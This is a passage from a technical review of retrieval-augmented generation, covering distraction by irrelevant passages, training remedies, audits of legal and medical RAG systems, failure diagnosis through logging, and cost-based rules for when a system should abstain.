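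The researchers tried two kinds of reward. For the outcome reward, a second language model acts as judge and checks only the final answer. The rationale-aware reward also checks the reasoning. The model being trained must copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning, and the judge compares that text with the reference. A model that guesses correctly, or answers from memory, earns the outcome reward but not the additional reward for reasoning.

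The next table averages the three retrieval tasks in NoisyBench, with hard negatives in the prompt.

| Model (all 2025) | No training | Supervised training | Outcome reward | Outcome and rationale-aware rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 18.4% | 27.4% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18.4% | 16.5% | 36.1% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.3% | 30.4% | 51.4% | 53.2% |

All three models improved with reinforcement learning and got worse with supervised training. The rationale-aware reward raised the Qwen models' scores by about 2 points but lowered the DeepSeek model's by 3. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the best score after training was only half a point higher than the score with the new prompt and no training.

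The published summary of all 11 tasks is more favourable, with the two rewards together raising the DeepSeek model's average by 306%. That average is a harmonic mean, and one near-zero score on a customer-service task inflates the gain, much as a near-zero score inflated the 80% drop in NoisyBench. The gain is 70% without that task, and 58% with a plain average of all 11. Another printed gain, 55.4% for Qwen3-4B with random documents, does not match the scores in the same row, which give about 25%.

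Lee and colleagues attribute the failure of supervised training to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during training on new data. The method alone can't explain the failure, because supervised training worked well for Amiraz and colleagues, who trained conventional models on short factual questions and tested them on questions of the same type. Lee and colleagues trained reasoning models on a broad collection of tasks and tested them on different tasks, so their models had more to forget.

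During training, the rationale-aware reward also reduced the share of reasoning that went wrong because of a distractor. This supports the idea that the reward changes how a model handles the passages. The retrieval scores are weaker evidence because it is unclear whether every prompt with hard negatives still contained the gold passages.

### Distracting documents in a model's original training

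Developers can also address the problem before releasing a model. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. To prepare it for long prompts, the company generated questions that the model could answer from documents in the prompt. This raised scores on standard long-context tests but made the model rely too much on whatever documents it received.

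Yandex measured distraction by asking each factual question twice, once without documents and once with related documents that did not contain the answer. Each prompt began with four worked examples. In the version with documents, the examples included documents that supported their answers.

The irrelevant documents lowered scores by 30% to 40% relative to scores without them. After the company added training questions with irrelevant documents, the drop shrank to 10%. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly without irrelevant documents would then score 54% with them, instead of 36% to 42%.

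The worked examples may have increased the original loss, because the documents contain the answer in all four examples but not in the test question. The test is still useful, because a retrieval system that usually finds the evidence creates a similar expectation.

A model could pass this test by ignoring documents, since none of the test documents contains the answer. The finished model evidently still uses them, because it scored 74.1% on a test that requires finding and combining figures from many financial documents in one prompt. That matched the best of the five other models that Yandex compared. But there is no comparable score from before the change in training, so the result doesn't show whether the model became slightly worse at using good documents.

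### Ignoring bad passages and using good ones

How much a loss with evidence matters depends on how often retrieval finds the evidence. If R is the share of questions for which it does, the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions give

accuracy after reranked training = 63.2 × R + 19.9 × (1 − R)

accuracy after hard training = 59.8 × R + 32.0 × (1 − R).

Hard training gives more correct answers than training on reranked results when R is below 78%, and fewer when R is above it. The overall scores imply that about 63% of the test prompts contained evidence, so hard training scored higher. The same calculation gives a threshold of 48% for PopQA and 95% for TriviaQA. A remedy that raises accuracy may therefore begin to lower it once the search system improves.

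Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Robustness Live?*, argue that earlier training methods handle this tension badly because they teach both skills at once. Their method, NeuRIT, first looks for the neurons (single units within a layer) that contribute most to a model's response to relevant and irrelevant documents. The first search found 7,380 candidates for relevant documents and 7,036 for irrelevant ones, with 6,240 neurons in both groups. This overlap suggests that few parts of a model are devoted only to rejecting bad passages, which may be why training one skill so easily affects the other.

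NeuRIT then trains the model in two stages. The first adjusts only neurons specific to irrelevant documents and teaches the model to produce nothing when no document helps. The second adjusts all the selected neurons and three whole layers, and teaches the model to summarise the useful evidence in a mix of relevant and irrelevant documents.

NeuRIT averaged 66.3% over seven question sets, compared with 60.1% for ordinary retrieval and 56.1% for the model from Yoran and co-workers. Some of these differences come from the underlying models, since Yoran's is based on Llama2-13B and another method in the comparison uses the newer Llama-3-8B. The averages also combine prompts with and without evidence, so they don't show whether teaching the skills separately removed the conflict.

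Adding a reranker gives a fairer comparison, because the model stays the same. It lowered the score of ordinary retrieval from 60.1% to 59.7% but raised NeuRIT's to 69.5%. Three other trained models gained between 1.0 and 3.8 points. In these tests, reranking helped only the models trained to use retrieved passages.

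## Running a system reliably: evidence from deployment and what to measure

A system can give a wrong answer because the search missed the evidence or because the model misused it, and the two faults need different repairs. Few public audits of deployed products separate them. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks supply questions, documents and reference answers but don't label the stage that failed. The audits that come closest to separating the faults find both, in proportions that vary widely between systems, so operators have to measure how often each occurs in their own.

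### Legal research tools

The most detailed audit of commercial products concerns American law. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, on 202 questions. They registered the questions in advance, ran them between March and May 2024, and graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The vendors did not document the models their products use.

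The products displayed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could compare these with the answers and look for one or more likely causes of each answer.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, share of all answers | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete or refused, share of all answers | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated, share of all answers | 17% | 33% | 17% |
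| Poor retrieval, share of hallucinated answers | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable source, share of hallucinated answers | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error, share of hallucinated answers | 28% | 61% | 49% |

Multiplying each cause's share of hallucinations by the product's hallucination rate gives how often that cause contributed to a hallucination across all questions. Poor retrieval contributed on about 8% of questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw, while reasoning errors contributed on about 5% for Lexis+ AI and 20% for Westlaw. Most of Westlaw's extra hallucinations therefore seem to come from misreading its sources. Westlaw also wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

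Some of the retrieval failures look like distraction. Asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term with a similar name. The cause of other failures is less clear. Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule with a case about tax court deadlines. The researchers could not see which excerpts had reached the model, so they could not tell whether the search or the model caused the error.

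The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates do not estimate errors in everyday use. Newer audits are scarce. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks, while the products change quickly.

### Medical questions and general-purpose services

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) examined a research system built from components common in published medical work. Eighteen medical experts checked its answers to 200 questions, some from patients and some in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the system retrieved 16 passages and gave them to GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, two 2024 models. Only 22% of the passages supported any part of the reference answer, and for 31% of the questions, no passage did.

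Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant and 1.8 relevant passages per answer, leaving out about half of the relevant passages available. Llama cited an average of 1.6 irrelevant and 1.2 relevant passages.

The experts also checked how often answers included the statements that a correct answer needs. For statements that none of the 16 passages supported, Llama's rate fell from 51.3% without retrieval to 44.8% with it, and GPT-4o's fell from 64.2% to 62.1%. The statements were the same in both conditions, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop. For statements that a passage supported and the model cited, retrieval raised Llama's rate from 50.5% to 56.9%.

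The mix of failures differs in other research systems. In *FAIR-RAG* (2025), 32.5% of failures came from retrieval and 31.0% from a flawed answer despite correct evidence. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) used models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and only 19 of 100 errors were retrieval misses. The rest were incomplete answers, unsupported additions, and inexact commands or names.

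In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), who all work for CustomGPT.ai, tested that company's commercial service with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's with GPT-5.4, and Google's with Gemini 3 Flash. In August 2026, they gave each service the same 1,000 documents and asked each of 1,000 factual questions three times. The documents contained answers to 982 of the questions. On those, CustomGPT.ai's service gave 64 wrong answers and Google's gave 70, each in more than 2,900 trials.

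CustomGPT.ai attached sources to 98% of its wrong answers, and Google's service attached them to all of its wrong answers. The researchers infer that the systems usually err by answering from sources that do not settle the question. That is plausible, but Google's service attached sources to practically every answer, right or wrong, so its 100% rate is weak evidence about the cause. In pilot runs, the researchers checked the retrieved text and found the answer there in about a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures, but the paper is inconsistent about whether these were all abstentions or included wrong answers.

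### Recording enough to find the cause

If a system keeps records, its operator can see things that an outside auditor cannot. Argonne National Laboratory runs an assistant that answers questions about its supercomputers. In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) diagnose the assistant's failures with two checks. The first tests whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer the question. The second searches the whole collection again with rewritten queries to check whether it contains the information at all.

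- If the retrieved passages were sufficient, the fault lies with the model or its instructions.
- If only the wider search finds the information, retrieval failed.
- If neither finds it, the documentation has a gap.

The component that makes these checks is not given the assistant's answer, because a bad answer could make good passages look insufficient. Jiang and colleagues applied the method to 2,174 exchanges with users. Refinements cut the share of failures without an assigned cause from 41.4% to 14.2%. The method's diagnosis matched the human experts' on 123 of 150 exchanges, up from 108, but still differed on almost one in five.

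The log should include the final prompt, because a system can find the evidence and then drop it to fit a length limit. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this a packing failure. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026), which concerns an assistant for creative work, recommends four more fields: an identifier for each search, its full ranked results, the item eventually used, and the identifier of the search that supplied that item. Without the last field, nobody can trace an item back to its search.

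### When more recall buys almost nothing

The breakdown of accuracy that helped to explain Jin's curves can also guide an operator's choice of how many passages to retrieve. With r for the share of questions whose evidence reaches the prompt, and g and u for the accuracy with and without it,

accuracy = r·g + (1 − r)·u.

Suppose an operator raises the number of passages from 5 to 20 and measures these invented values:

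| Passages | r | g | u | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.605 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.608 |

The ten-point increase in recall produced three more correct answers per 1,000 questions. If g and u had stayed the same, accuracy would have reached 0.67, or 65 more correct answers.

The formula cannot show whether distraction caused the difference, because g is calculated over a different set of questions in each case. The 20-passage prompts contain evidence for an extra 100 questions per 1,000, and those may be harder. The next table gives two scenarios that both produce the values above.

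| Group, per 1,000 questions | Correct with 5 passages | Correct with 20, if distraction is the cause | Correct with 20, if the new questions are harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 with evidence in both prompts | 560 | 511 | 560 |
| 100 with evidence only among the 20 | 21 | 73 | 24 |
| 200 without evidence in either | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 605 | 608 | 608 |

In the first case, the system loses 49 correct answers when the prompt gets longer, and a good filter might recover them. In the second, it loses none, so removing irrelevant passages would achieve nothing. The evidence found for the extra 100 questions just barely helps. To tell the two cases apart, the operator has to compare the system's answers to the same questions under both settings.

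These measurements also need to be made on the complete system, with a collection of realistic size. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) tested combinations of retrieval components, using GPT-5.1 to write the answers. Based on their separate gains, three components should have improved search quality by 46.6% when combined, but they improved it by 17.2%. The configuration that performed best on small collections trailed by 13.7% on a collection of 200,000 documents.

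The number of passages can also vary by question. Dado and colleagues trained predictors of whether retrieval would help with a given question, using models that included Falcon3-10B (2024). Using the retrieved passages only when a predictor indicated a gain gave better answers than always using them. Predictors based only on the question and general statistics about the collection did not work, so the system has to run the search before deciding whether to use the results.

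### A paired test for distraction

An operator can measure distraction by running each question twice, first with only the evidence in the prompt, then with the same evidence plus the passages the system's search returned, excluding any that contain the answer. The instructions and the position of the evidence should stay the same. A harmful flip occurs when a correct answer becomes wrong or turns into an abstention, and a helpful flip occurs when the answer becomes correct.

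Suppose the operator tests 500 questions. The system answers 400 correctly with the evidence alone and 380 with the irrelevant passages added. These invented results break down as follows:

| With evidence alone | Then right | Then an answer from an irrelevant passage | Then another error | Then abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (400) | 370 | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong (100) | 10 | 10 | 74 | 6 |

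The added passages cause 30 harmful flips and 10 helpful ones. Accuracy falls by 4 points, from 80% to 76%, but 6% of the questions go from a right answer to a wrong one. Someone who uses the system every day will notice these new errors, because a better answer to one question does not make up for a worse answer to another.

McNemar's exact test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the 40 flips. If the added passages had no net effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 tests (p = 0.002). An approximate 95% interval for the net loss is 1.5 to 6.5 points. Treating the 80% and 76% as results from two separate sets of questions would give a p-value of about 0.13, and the operator might wrongly dismiss the loss as chance.

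Some flips happen without any change to the prompt. In a study by do Rosario and colleagues, roughly 1% to 3% of outcomes changed when the same questions were repeated. On 500 questions, that would be 5 to 15 flips. These flips tend to cancel out in the net loss but inflate the 6%, so the operator should also run the evidence-only prompt a second time and count the flips between the two runs.

In real systems, averages also hide answers that change between right and wrong. *RouteDRAG* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary retrieval with an agent that searched repeatedly through long documents. On one question set, the agent corrected 3.09% of the answers and made 2.09% wrong that had been right, for a net gain of 1.00 percentage point. On another, it corrected 6.69% and made 3.57% wrong.

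A report on the invented test of 500 questions should give that total and four figures together: accuracy (76.0%), wrong answers (21.2%), abstentions (2.8%) and the switching ratio (5.6%). The switching ratio is the share of questions on which the system switched to an answer from an irrelevant passage, here 28. It resembles the misrepresentation ratio but compares against the answer given with the evidence instead of the answer from memory. The switching ratio would mislead on its own because it leaves out 12 of the 30 harmful flips and includes 10 switches from one wrong answer to another.

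The paired test covers only questions whose evidence is in the prompt. A second test, using questions whose answers are not in the collection, measures how often the system declines to answer.

### Checking that irrelevant passages lack the answer

A distraction test is reliable only if the passages labelled irrelevant really are irrelevant. *MoGround* (2026) used a search system to add captions to questions about images, then had a language model check whether each caption was irrelevant. The model rejected 9.6% of the captions, 5.8% because they asserted a wrong answer and 3.7% because they asserted the correct one. After these were removed, two people judged about 98% of the remaining captions irrelevant. Removing captions that assert a wrong answer matters as much as removing those that assert the correct one, because they make the test measure the effect of false information instead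 of distraction.

If text passages also had a 9.6% error rate and the errors were independent, a prompt with four supposedly irrelevant passages would have a 33% chance of including at least one mislabelled passage, and a prompt with ten would have a 64% chance. Such errors can hide some of the harm from distraction, because a passage with the correct answer helps the model. They can also exaggerate the harm, as the unlisted answers in Jin's tests may have done.

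An operator can first search the passages for the correct answer and its variants, then have a model label each remaining passage as supporting the answer, partly supporting it, asserting a different answer, or doing none of these. A person should check a sample of the labels and read every prompt that produced a flip. In the invented test, that means reading 40 prompts, perhaps a day's work.

### Why a wrong answer with a real source is hard to notice

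An error is harder to catch when the answer cites a real passage than when it cites an invented source, which a reader can expose with a search. The real passage is usually about the right subject and may contain the exact words in the answer. To find the error, the reader has to open the source and check whether it supports the claim, which is much of the work the system was supposed to save.

One of Westlaw's answers to Magesh and colleagues stated that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*. The case exists and the court used nearly the same words, but it was describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

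Company documents can also mislead in ways that are harder to notice. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example in which a system was asked how much Green Fields Co. raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the system answered that the company had raised nothing. A reader who checked the source would find the right company and year, and nothing that contradicts the answer.

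Professionals do miss such errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI errors by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it does not support. The tracker does not show how many of these errors came from retrieval systems.

Automatic citation checking is only a partial safeguard. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 (2025), working as an agent, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55.0%. If both figures come from the same counts, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

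A statement can be true even if the passage it cites is irrelevant. In the medical study by Kim and colleagues, 95.2% of GPT-4o's statements that cited irrelevant passages were still true, as were 85.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's. A reader who finds that a source doesn't support a statement therefore still has to look elsewhere to learn whether the statement is true.

### When abstaining is worth its cost

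Do Rosario and colleagues use a simple rule to weigh errors against abstentions. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost k and an abstention cost nothing. A system that is right with probability p then gains p − k(1 − p) on average by answering, so it should answer only if

p ≥ k / (k + 1).

If a wrong answer does k = 4 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. Abstaining can also do harm, for example when an employee must spend time looking up the answer. If that harm is c times the benefit of a correct answer, the threshold falls to (k − c) / (k + 1), which is 70% for c = 0.5.

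The researchers tested abstention by asking 18 questions that the collection could not answer, three times each. Google's service answered in 53 of the 54 trials, with 33 right answers and 20 wrong ones. OpenAI's answered in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9, and each was right in 6. Answering almost every time, as Google's service did, scored better than always abstaining as long as k, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a right one, was below 1.65. But these questions were about public facts. A model is unlikely to know the contents of a private contract, so answering almost every question about one would produce mostly errors.

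Operators also have to decide whether to accept correct answers that the documents don't support. Do Rosario and colleagues penalised these answers as if they were wrong. With k = 9, their method gives Google's service a score of 0.588 and CustomGPT.ai's 0.645. If unsupported correct answers counted as correct, Google's service would score higher than CustomGPT.ai's, at 0.698 to 0.665. OpenAI's service scores highest under both rules.

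In practice, a system cannot detect missing evidence with certainty, and a more cautious system abstains needlessly more often. Demir measured this trade-off on 5,314 excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites a case, and the model must pick which of five options states what that case decided, or choose "none". In 1,670 excerpts, Demir replaced the correct option with a similar one from another case. The models date from 2026, except GPT-4o-mini (2024), and those with adjustable reasoning ran at the lowest setting.

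| Model | Picked an option when none was right | Chose "none" when the right option was there |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev is a decision model, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It made the fewest wrong picks but rejected the right option about a quarter of the time.

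Demir also paired Gemini with another decision model, Perplexity's pplx-decider, and accepted Gemini's answer only when the two agreed. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all excerpts, while needless reviews by a person rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Correct results barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.0%. Per 100 excerpts, the second model therefore prevents 9.0 wrong citations and adds 9.7 needless reviews, which is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as harmful as a needless review. In legal work the ratio is probably far higher, because a wrong citation can lead to court sanctions, while a review takes a lawyer one more lookup.
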